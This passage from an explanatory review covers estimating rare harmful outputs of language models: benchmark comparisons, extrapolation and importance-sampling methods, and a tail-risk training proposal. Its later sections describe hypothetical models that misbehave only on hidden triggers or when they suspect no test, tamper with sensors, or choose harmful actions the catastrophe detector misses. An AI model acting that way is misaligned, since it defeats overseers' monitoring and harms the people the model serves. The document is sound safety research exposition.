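Parulekar and Liu recommend α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons, about 2 for monitoring a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The auditing range is extreme, since setting α = 4 penalizes a tenfold underestimate about 1,750 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

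Their comparison also includes GA-AMLS and uses the corrected QLD code. The averages over the eight distributions, with γ = 0, were:

| Setting | Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-symmetric (α = 1.5) | 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates worse (α = 2) | 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
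| | 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Under the near-symmetric loss, GA-AMLS had the lowest score in 19 of the 24 cases, QLD in four and ITGIS in one. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on average only because of the "hex" distribution, where GA-AMLS scored 273 and QLD scored 66. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD averaged 52.

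With α = 2, QLD had the lowest loss in all 24 cases. In 2024, under nearly the same loss, it had the lowest in only one, so the change of formula can't explain the reversal. The corrected code helped QLD, but the larger difference is that the newer comparison used unadjusted estimates. This loss penalizes overestimates only lightly, and QLD's raw estimates are usually too high, whereas importance sampling often returns zero.

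GA-AMLS does worse than QLD at α = 2 because its errors fall on both sides of the truth. Its estimates are less biased overall, but some are far too low. QLD also has a few severe underestimates, and its average of 14,600 on the two-layer "hex" case could come from a single estimate of zero for a token with a probability near 10⁻⁶.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 at α = 2 narrowed QLD's lead without reversing it, because QLD overestimates the rarest tokens most.

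### How much does a zero cost?

The importance sampling scores depend heavily on ε. For the near-symmetric comparison, Parulekar and Liu set it to 3.5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate of zero then costs about as much as an estimate of 3.5 × 10⁻¹² would if ε were zero, whatever the token's true probability:

| True probability | Loss for an estimate of zero | Equivalent underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 290 times too low |
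| 10⁻⁷ | 334 | 29,000 times too low |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,377 | 2.9 million times too low |

A method that returned zero every time would score about 600 on each of the three models, according to a rough calculation from the published numbers of tokens in each probability range. MHIS did somewhat better than this baseline, and ITGIS did no better than the baseline on the four-layer model.

If each zero counted as an estimate of 10⁻⁹, the bottom of the benchmark's range, the same all-zero method would have a loss of only about 30, lower than QLD's average on any of the models. A large part of importance sampling's high loss therefore comes from the penalty for returning zero when it finds no hits.

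No choice of value for a zero estimate is neutral, because a zero means only that the search found nothing, and recording it as 10⁻⁹ requires knowing where the benchmark's range ends. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. GA-AMLS kept its near-symmetric lead on the one- and four-layer models at every ε tested, and QLD kept its lead at α = 2 for every ε at or above their chosen value. The importance sampling methods' scores fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their position relative to the other methods changed.

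The temperatures may have produced more zeros. Parulekar and Liu kept the temperatures Wu and Hilton had tuned for the 2024 comparison, in which recalibration reduced the penalty for zeros.

### A constant guess beats all four raw methods

The 2026 comparison doesn't include a constant guess, although the 2024 one did. All the reference probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a guess of 10⁻⁷ for every token is never off by more than a factor of 100, and its near-symmetric loss never exceeds 16.2. Its average loss, calculated from the published token counts, is about 4.7 on each model. The lowest average loss of any method in the comparison was 17, and the lowest loss in any single case was 6.2.

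The same is true at α = 2. Answering 10⁻⁶ every time would score about 2.7, compared with 7.9 for QLD's best average and 3.1 for its best single case.

The constant does better because these averages depend mostly on the largest errors. Under the near-symmetric loss, one estimate that is 10,000 times too low has a loss of 196, as much as 66 tenfold errors combined. A method could be close to the truth for most tokens and still do worse than the constant because of a few very large errors.

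The guess also has an unfair advantage because it uses the benchmark's range. Someone assessing a new behaviour wouldn't know whether its probability was 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻²⁰, and a constant can't help them tell which of two behaviours is rarer. In 2024, recalibration gave every method the same information about the range, and all of them then beat the constant, though GLD did so only narrowly. The two comparisons suggest that the estimates help identify which tokens are rarer, but that their raw values aren't yet reliable enough to use without checking them against known probabilities.

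The standard deviation of the errors across tokens within a single case ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD and from 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS, on a base-10 log scale. For a constant guess, it is about 1.2 if the true probabilities are evenly distributed on that scale. Both methods are therefore clearly more informative than a constant guess in their best cases, but less consistent in their worst.

### Noise in the reference values

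The relative standard error of the reference values falls from about 48% at 10⁻⁹ to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

This noise is too small to explain the scores. If the reference value were off by a factor of 1.5, a method that reported the true value would have a near-symmetric loss of only about 0.08, while the losses at the rare end are around 18 for GA-AMLS and 100 for QLD. The noise matters more when γ is above zero, because the extra weight goes to the tokens with the noisiest references.

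The benchmark includes a token only if the 2³² runs produced it at least five times, which adds a small bias. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of reaching that count, and the benchmark would then overstate its probability by a factor of at least two. Some correct estimates near the bottom of the range must therefore look like underestimates.

Parulekar and Liu sorted the targets by how often they appeared in the reference runs. The table shows the near-symmetric losses, with the counts converted to probabilities.

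| Reference probability | 1 layer: QLD / GA-AMLS | 2 layers: QLD / GA-AMLS | 4 layers: QLD / GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 139 / 18 | 108 / 18 | 95 / 19 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 96 / 19 | 76 / 17 | 72 / 16 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 / 16 | 51 / 21 | 45 / 12 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 / 21 | 36 / 28 | 33 / 20 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 14 / 13 | 15 / 89 | 10 / 31 |

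QLD's loss rises steadily as tokens get rarer, because its overestimates grow. GA-AMLS shows no such trend, and most of its lead comes from the rarest tokens. QLD does better on the most common tokens in the two- and four-layer models.

The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of tokens. Dropping every target with fewer than 50 reference hits removes the noisiest values, but also the region where GA-AMLS has its largest advantage. On the remaining tokens, QLD has the lower average loss on the two-layer model (31, against 51 for GA-AMLS), while GA-AMLS still has the lower loss on the one- and four-layer models. The third row of the table is probably the fairest evidence for GA-AMLS, since its reference values have a relative error of at most 14% and GA-AMLS still has the lower loss on all three models.

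### What each estimate costs

On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS took a median of 408 seconds per target, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. Across the three models, GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and used 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations, not counting the shared model runs.

The difference matters most when screening many outputs. At these speeds, estimating the probabilities of all 48,262 tokens for one input distribution would take about 18 hours with QLD, 40 days with ITGIS, 74 days with MHIS and 228 days with GA-AMLS.

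The comparison between GA-AMLS and importance sampling is also unequal in computation. GA-AMLS runs the full model no more often than the other methods, but each of its moves requires a multiplication by the unembedding matrix. These multiplications add up to about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per target, over 40 times as many as MHIS uses. Nobody has reported how well MHIS scores with 40 times its usual computation.

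Plain sampling is more competitive than the benchmark's rules make it look, because one set of samples can be used for every target. Running ITGIS or MHIS on 256 targets takes about 16.8 million model runs. The same number of plain samples, shared across all the targets, would estimate a token probability of 10⁻⁶ to within about 25%. Running GA-AMLS on 256 targets takes as many operations as about 2.2 billion plain runs of the two-layer model, roughly half the number used to compute the reference values.

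This calculation would change for a larger model or a single target. Most of the compute in GA-AMLS depends on the width of the last layer and the size of the vocabulary, so adding layers increases the compute needed for plain sampling and importance sampling but not for each GA-AMLS move. All the published timings come from models with at most four layers, where running the whole network takes only a few times as much compute as one multiplication by the unembedding matrix.

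## What has been tried on large models and whole responses?

All the benchmark results for fitted activation distributions come from transformers with at most four layers, tested on a single output token with input tokens drawn independently of one another. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested such a fit on a large model or a whole response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on whole responses, estimates probabilities as low as the benchmark's on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, but it uses importance sampling.

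### From one token to a response

A model writes a response one token at a time, and each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next. The number of possible responses grows very quickly with length. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 120 million parameters, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

Choosing a token is also a discontinuous step. If two tokens have logits of 7.01 and 7.00, a tiny change in the activation can reverse their order, and every later activation can then be completely different. Activations at the second position therefore form separate clusters, one for each possible first token. A single Gaussian would put much of its probability between the clusters, and moment propagation would have to handle a new set of clusters after every token.

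We can avoid this problem for one fixed sentence. Suppose the target response consists of ten particular tokens. We can run the model on the prompt followed by the first nine, and record the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit at all ten positions. At temperature 0, the model would produce the sentence exactly when all ten gaps are positive. These ten conditions again define a convex region, in a space that combines the ten activations.

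The fit would then have to capture how the positions depend on one another. Suppose the model produces the first token on one prompt in 10,000, and each of the other nine on one prompt in ten. Treating the tokens as independent gives a probability of 10⁻¹³ for the whole sentence. If the prompts that produce the first token also produce all the others, the true probability is 10⁻⁴.

A harmful behaviour can have a huge number of wordings, and the activations that lead to any of them generally don't form a convex region. For example, suppose "Sure" and "Certainly" both count as the behaviour, and the only other token is "Sorry". If one activation gives these three tokens logits of 3, 0 and 2, and another gives them 0, 3 and 2, "Sure" has the highest logit in the first case and "Certainly" in the second. Halfway between these activations, the logits are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so "Sorry" has the highest.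 We could estimate the two tokens separately and add the results, but we couldn't do this for 10⁴⁷ responses. Without convexity, the nearest-point bound no longer holds and QLD can't count its pairs by finding a single interval.

GA-AMLS needs a score that shows how close an activation is to the event, though the event's region doesn't have to be convex. For a single token, the logit gap provides this score, but a judgement such as "this response is harmful" is only yes or no. The ideal score would be the probability that the response will turn out harmful, given the text so far. But Yang and colleagues note that before the first token, this score is the probability we want to estimate.

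Dependence between the tokens of real prompts doesn't prevent an activation fit, but real prompts also fall into types, and one type may account for nearly all the risk. Suppose the logit gap has a standard deviation of 2 for every type, with a mean of −20 on 99% of prompts and −10 on the other 1%. The true chance of a positive gap is about 0.01 × Φ(−5), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁹. A single Gaussian with the overall mean and variance gives 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, even though a sample of 65,536 prompts would include about 655 of the risky type.

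### What researchers have used instead

Two groups have extrapolated from probabilities that are easier to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. A 2026 forum post by Pernice and Aranguri extrapolates from less safe versions of a model to the model itself. Three other groups oversample rare responses and correct for the distortion this introduces: Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

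| Work | Models | What is random | Assumption about the tail | Must the rare output appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLD, for comparison | Up to 4 layers | Prompt | Gaussian fitted to all the gaps | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Prompt and response | Straight line fitted to the ten highest scores | Not for a fixed wording |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Response | Log failure rate is linear between two models | Only in blends of the two models |
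| Angell and colleagues | Five open chat models | Response | None | Yes, from a modified model |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Response | None | Yes, in a biased random walk |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Response | None | Yes, from a modified model |

### Fitting the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues begin with the probability p that a given prompt produces the behaviour, and ask how high p will get among many future prompts. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three families of distributions once it is suitably rescaled. The researchers assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel family, which implies that far enough into the tail

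ln Pr(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in their evaluation set and extend it. The forecast for the riskiest of n prompts is the score that a prompt exceeds with probability 1/n.

The line implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

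Like GLD, this method extrapolates from a fitted tail, but it fits the tail using only the ten most extreme values. Jones and colleagues compared it with a method much closer to GLD, which fits a Gaussian using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. They tested both on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 for the last row of the table. The table shows the methods' average errors on a log scale, converted to factors.

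| Forecast | Error, fitting the ten highest scores | Error, fitting all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n prompts | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one target output in n responses | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The Gaussian fit underestimated the highest p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the extreme-value fit's error for the highest p by a factor of about five, but the Gaussian fit's by only about 20%. This is what we would expect if the Gaussian has the wrong shape in the tail. But the two methods had similar errors when the researchers averaged a model's answers over ten multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions.

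Most of these tests define the behaviour as one exact sentence or a keyword within it. However small p is, it can then be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling, but it excludes every other wording. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any response containing the keyword and estimated p from 100 to 500 samples per prompt. The average error for the highest p was only about 1.5-fold, but these behaviours were common enough to observe in a few hundred samples.

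The forecasts depend heavily on ten data points. They assume that future prompts come from the same distribution and that the evaluation set already reaches the part of the tail where the line is straight. Like the other fits, this one would miss a trigger that never occurs in the sample.

We could try the same idea on the benchmark by fitting only the largest values among GLD's 65,536 recorded gaps. The largest gap corresponds to a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ would mean extrapolating by a factor of about 150. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of up to 900 for the highest p. Estimating 10⁻⁹ would take a factor of 15,000, far more than they tested. Neither benchmark comparison includes a method like this.

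### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with a harmful request. They use a second version of the model that refuses less often. At each token, they blend the two models' logits:

blended logit = α × (original logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe logit).

They measure the compliance rate at several values of α where compliance is common enough to observe, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to α = 1, the original model. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ at α = 1.

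If compliance depended on a single choice between two tokens, its log-odds would be exactly linear in α. For small probabilities, the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability, so the log-probability would also follow a nearly straight line. A whole response involves many choices, so the straight line is only an empirical pattern in that case. It could fail if the original model sometimes complies for reasons that don't apply to the less safe version.

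The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, but only on a ranking test. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts where the model never complied in 100 attempts and tested how well each method separated those with at least one compliant response in 100,000 from those with none. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the score unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are the right size.

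The fitting procedure may also push the estimates upwards. It tests blends progressively closer to the original model and stops at the first one with no compliant responses. If a blend's true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 100 responses has a 39% chance of containing at least one compliant response. The fit includes the blend only in those cases, with a recorded rate of at least 1%, which makes the fitted line less steep.

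Their method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison they drew responses directly from the less safe model. Angell and colleagues adjust their modified model to keep it closer to the original, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

### Sampling rare responses

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole responses, which they draw from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often. Each response's weight is a product of one probability ratio per token, so the weights of long responses can vary widely. If the ratio varies independently by about 20% from token to token, the logarithm of the weight for a 200-token response has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Weights would then routinely differ by a factor of 17, and a few responses could dominate the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can mix the two models or let the original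 model finish the response.

They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, it matched the estimates from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, so a reference value of 10⁻³ is based on only about ten hits and has a 95% confidence interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

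Some of the estimates are far too small to check this way. For Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a rewording that had the same meaning and was not designed to get around the model's safeguards. Indirect evidence suggests that such differences are real. When the researchers drew 100 plain samples per request from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. The risk therefore depends strongly on the prompt as well as on the random choice of response. Estimates like these could replace the fixed wordings in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

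Dorman and colleagues sample from a biased version of the model's distribution, which doesn't require a second model. They multiply the probability of each completion by an exponential function of a score, such as how difficult the text is to read. To sample from the biased distribution, they cut a completion at a random point, have the model generate a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to how the score changed. They repeat this with different strengths of bias and combine the samples to recover the original distribution.

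Their model, TinyStories-8M, has about 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. They studied two scores, readability and the log-probability of the completion, and both had strongly non-Gaussian distributions. Using the same number of generated tokens as 4.2 million plain completions, they estimated probability densities orders of magnitude below those that plain sampling could reach. The estimates in the far tails are less certain, because doubling the length of the random walks changed some of them by nearly their full value and no independent reference values exist.

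The method works best with a score that changes gradually. For a yes-or-no event, Dorman and colleagues recommend substituting a smoother score, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it produced no examples of them, possibly because rewriting part of a text rarely leads to a completely different kind of response.

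Yang and colleagues also sample from a modified model, but they train it for each event. Angell and colleagues build and tune theirs using examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be hard to find when the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train with a substitute signal that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can start before anyone has seen the event. A penalty keeps the modified model close to the original, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty's strength when a few weights begin to dominate.

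The tests covered more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. With 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of the GPT-2 Small estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events.

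The 800-fold gain isn't directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold gain that Angell and colleagues report. Plain sampling needs 1,000 times as many samples at a probability of 10⁻⁷ as at 10⁻⁴, so there is much more room for improvement with rarer events. The events also differ. Yang and colleagues chose events for which they could obtain reliable reference probabilities, while Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a response was harmful.

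## What could these estimates do that a search for failures cannot?

Importance sampling performed best in the 2024 comparison, but it can only count failures that it finds. Some failures may be practically impossible to find, and these are the main reason to keep working on activation-based estimates. Developers might also be able to train a model to lower such an estimate, which would be a different kind of safety training from correcting the failures that a search finds.

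### The hash argument

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen hash. Changing one character of the input changes about half of the bits in the hash, so finding an input whose hash is close to the chosen one doesn't help with finding an input that matches it.

Wu considers a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Importance sampling would return zero for any chosen hash, because no search would find an input that produces it. But we can still estimate the hash's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ if we treat the output as random.

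The accuracy of this estimate depends on the inputs. If they are random 512-bit strings, each hash comes from about 2²⁵⁶ inputs, and the estimate should be almost exact. If they have only 128 bits, nearly every hash has a true probability of zero and a very few have a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the estimate is right only on average across hashes. We can test the assumption of randomness on a more common event. A hash should begin with 20 zero bits about once in a million inputs, so 100 million random inputs should give about 95 such hashes.

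The example proves that estimation can be easy even when a search has no realistic chance of success, but it doesn't show that a trained network's failures are like a hash function's outputs. We can treat SHA-256 as random because it has no known structure that favours one output over another, whereas training selects a network's weights for the behaviour they produce.

Selection can make a simple estimate badly wrong. Suppose a model's input is a list of true-or-false values, and the model fails when the input meets all of 100 conditions. Each condition names three of the values and rules out one of their eight combinations. A random input meets any one condition with probability 7/8, so treating the conditions as independent gives a failure probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is the correct average over randomly chosen conditions. But if somebody selects 100 conditions that all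 hold whenever the first value is true, the model fails on at least half of all inputs. No known method estimates such probabilities accurately and quickly for every set of conditions, so estimation isn't always easier than search.

### A distribution wide enough to cover deployment

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, Alignment Research Center imagines an AI engineering assistant M that reads a project description x and proposes an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. Developers can use C during training, but running it on every action after deployment would be too expensive. They want to know

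Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that lead to harm and developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. This can fail if users later search harder than the red team did, or if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating the red team's process for producing inputs as the distribution D. Developers could then try to estimate the chance that the team produces a catastrophic input, which may be small but real even if the team has never found one.

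Wu and Hilton suggested using a very wide distribution D to catch models that behave well only in training. Wu gives the example of a model that checks the dates on newspaper headlines. Suppose it misbehaves only when a headline is from after a certain day. Developers who test it only on older documents will never see it misbehave, but a distribution that fills in dates at random will sometimes include later dates.

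We can say exactly how wide D has to be. Let P be the distribution of inputs in deployment, and suppose D(x) is at least δP(x) for every input x. Then

(probability of catastrophe under P) ≤ (probability of catastrophe under D)/δ.

If δ is 10⁻⁹ and the developers will accept one catastrophe per million deployment inputs, the probability of a catastrophe under D must be at most 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling.

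Making D wider usually makes δ smaller. For example, choosing every token uniformly at random would cover all possible inputs, but with the benchmark's vocabulary, a particular four-token date would appear in a 32-token input with a probability of only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The rest of the text would be gibberish, and a model that checks for signs of testing might detect the test from it.

Some cues may lie outside any distribution the developers can write down. For example, a model might fail only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that people may solve one day. If the developers can't produce the solution, D will give it almost no probability, and the bound will be useless.

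Even a rough estimate could be useful. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses them deliberately should have a much higher rate than a harmless one. If the two rates were 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁴⁰, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a billion and still distinguish the models. But the estimate would have to account for the cue that triggers the action, and the hidden-trigger example showed that a fit to ordinary activations can miss a cue completely.

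### Two kinds of training signal

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower some number. To use it to lower an estimate, developers need to know how small changes in the weights would change the estimate.

An importance sampling estimate is zero if none of the sampled inputs cause the failure, so training cannot lower it. Even when some do, a tiny change to the network usually leaves the same inputs failing, so the gradient is still zero. Developers would have to use a smoother quantity, such as the probability that the model gives the target token on each failing input. They would then be collecting failures and training the model to avoid them, which, as Wu points out, is essentially adversarial training.

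An estimate based on activations can give a training signal even when no failures have been found. In the first GLD example, the logit gap had a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2.4, which gave an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Lowering the mean by 0.1 reduces this estimate by about 20%. Lowering the standard deviation by 0.1 reduces it by about two-thirds.

Every sampled input affects both the mean and the standard deviation. In this example, the gradient for an input whose gap is z standard deviations above the mean is proportional to z + 0.2. Training would therefore lower the target's logit on inputs with larger gaps but raise it on inputs more than 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, because that also narrows the distribution.

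Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't provide a gradient in its standard form. Its estimate is a count of accepted pairs, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged.

The Alignment Research Center suggests a version based on covariance propagation. The red team searches for a risky Gaussian input distribution rather than a single catastrophic input, choosing the mean and covariance that make the estimated probability of catastrophe as high as possible. The developers then train the model to lower the estimate under that distribution.

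These estimates could help most with events too rare to appear in ordinary training. Wu and colleagues argue that training a model on a good estimate could still teach it to avoid such events.

### Experiments that trained on an estimate

Wu tested the idea on very small classifiers, networks with at most 90 weights. Each one reads a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one at a time, and has to output the position of the second largest. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the answer is 4.

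A classifier's accuracy is the probability that it answers a random input correctly, so it is the same kind of quantity as a tail probability, only much larger. It also has the same gradient problem, because each sampled answer is either right or wrong. The standard solution is to train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. This loss is smooth, but it rewards a model for becoming more confident in answers it already gets right.

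Wu's alternative, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP), calculates an estimate of the accuracy without sampling:

1. Start with one Gaussian for each choice of the largest and second-largest positions in the list.
2. At each ReLU unit, split every Gaussian into the part where the unit is active and the part where it isn't.
3. Replace each part with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance.
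4. Keep only the 10,000 Gaussians with the most probability, so that their number doesn't double at every unit.
5. After the last unit, estimate how often the correct answer has the highest logit.

The main experiment covered 16 network sizes, with lists of four to eight numbers. For each size, Wu trained five networks on cross-entropy until they stopped improving and kept the most accurate. The 16 he kept had accuracies between 29% and 86%. He then continued training each one on GMHP and, separately, on two losses that use samples. Both of these sample-based losses depend on the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest other logit. Sigmoid separation loss is a smoothed version of accuracy that changes most when this margin is near zero. Hook loss penalises every margin below 1. The averages in the table are calculated from his results for individual networks.

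| Objective | Uses samples? | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points | Networks improved | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMHP | No | +0.5 | 11 of 16 | −3.1 to +3.3 |
| Sigmoid separation loss | Yes | +1.6 | 14 of 16 | −1.9 to +4.1 |
| Hook loss | Yes | −2.0 | 4 of 16 | −6.7 to +1.9 |

Wu considers this the first compelling example of a calculated estimate beating a standard machine learning technique. But sigmoid separation loss did better than GMHP on 13 of the 16 networks. Much of the improvement over cross-entropy may therefore come from training directly for accuracy, which can also be done with samples.

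For lists of three numbers, Wu could compute the accuracy exactly from the areas of regions on a sphere. Training a network with three hidden units on this value raised its accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, a gain of 1.6 points, more than the 0.9-point gain from sigmoid separation loss. But training was unstable, and the accuracy later dropped to 83.1% before recovering.

On one network that Wu examined, GMHP put the accuracy many percentage points too low, yet the estimate and the true accuracy rose together during training. An inaccurate estimate can therefore still be useful for training. But GMHP's estimate became less useful when Wu kept fewer Gaussians, apparently because training improved the largest regions of input space at the expense of smaller ones. A rare failure would lie in one of these small regions, which the method discards first.

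Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Both had four hidden layers, with 8 units per layer in the student and 16 in the teacher, whose weights were random. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than one trained on samples with a similar amount of computation per step. This may be because the method's accuracy guarantees cover only random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Wu and colleagues also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used propagated moments to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

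None of these experiments was designed to make a rare event rarer. They show that gradient descent can use a calculated estimate, at least in small networks, but not that doing so makes a model safer.

### Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk

When gradient descent trains a model to lower an estimate, the easiest way to lower it may be to increase the estimate's error. In the earlier GLD example, a pattern in one input in 100,000 raised the target's logit by 12, and the true probability was about 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the sample contains no input with the pattern, and training reduces the standard deviation of the ordinary gaps from 2.4 to 2 without changing their mean. The estimate falls by a factor of 290, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. But the true probability is still about 5 × 10⁻⁶, because half of the inputs with the pattern still produce the target.

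Wu's experiments contain a milder example. On five of the 16 networks, training to raise the estimated accuracy lowered the real accuracy.

A guaranteed upper bound would prevent this, because the true probability could never exceed it. Researchers who study small changes to a network's input already compute guaranteed bounds by tracking the range of values that each unit can take. But ranges ignore how quantities depend on one another. If x is between 0 and 1, the ranges alone allow x − x to be anything from −1 to 1, although it is always zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the bound provides very little information. A best guess lacks the guarantee, but it can stay informative in a deep network.

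A better estimator would have to track the dependencies that matter, which might be only those that training creates because they serve a function. Training leaves the rest more or less random. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but they leave the details to future work.

The estimator might need to capture much of what the network has learned. For example, a model might invent fake weapon instructions for a novel but never give real ones. An estimator that treats "writes instructions" and "uses correct chemistry" as independent would overestimate the chance of real instructions. Training the model to lower that estimate might make it worse at fiction or chemistry without making it safer.

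### The detector's blind spots

The proposal also needs a catastrophe detector, and nobody knows how to build a reliable one. Wu suggests using a weaker model that developers trust, with a very large amount of time to evaluate each action. It could also query the stronger model, run experiments, and flag anything it can't explain.

If the stronger model knows of harmful actions that the detector never recognises, it can choose those and appear harmless. Even a perfect estimate of C(M(x)) would then be zero. Training against the estimate would make this worse by rewarding the model for replacing harmful actions the detector catches with ones it misses. Ordinary training against a monitor has the same weakness.

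The detector can miss most harmful actions and still be useful, provided it has some chance of catching each kind. Alignment Research Center gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond and might tamper with the sensors to hide a theft. Even skilled tampering might be detectable one time in a trillion. A filter that caught so few thefts would be useless in deployment, but developers with a good enough estimator could still estimate and reduce the probability of detectable tampering.

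False alarms limit how small a risk these estimates can reveal. Suppose a dangerous cue has probability 10⁻⁹ under D and the detector catches one harmful action in a million, so a dangerous model's harmful actions trigger it with probability 10⁻¹⁵. If strange but harmless actions trigger the detector with probability 10⁻¹², they will hide the difference between a dangerous model and a safe one. Wu therefore says catastrophe must be defined so strictly that a model couldn't meet the definition by accident.

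### Estimating through a chain of reasoning

A detector that writes out long reasoning before its verdict is also much harder to analyse. If it has 30 layers and writes 1,000 tokens first, a layer-by-layer estimate has to pass through 30,000 layers, with a discontinuous choice of token after every 30. If each layer inflated the estimate by 1%, the final estimate would be too large by a factor of about 10¹³⁰.

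The estimator's errors might not build up like this, because capable models can reason for a long time without their own small errors accumulating. Something in the computation must correct those errors, and an estimator that captured this correction could stay accurate too. It would probably have to track high-level properties of the reasoning instead of individual activations. Estimating a single pass through a large model may already require this, in which case extending the estimator to a chain of reasoning would be easier than it seems.

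But useful reasoning often involves considering a wrong answer before rejecting it. For example, a detector might list several warning signs and then correctly conclude that an action is safe. If the estimator assigned even a one-in-a-million probability to the opposite conclusion, its estimate for a harmless model would be around 10⁻⁶, far too high to distinguish that model from one that causes a detectable catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁵.
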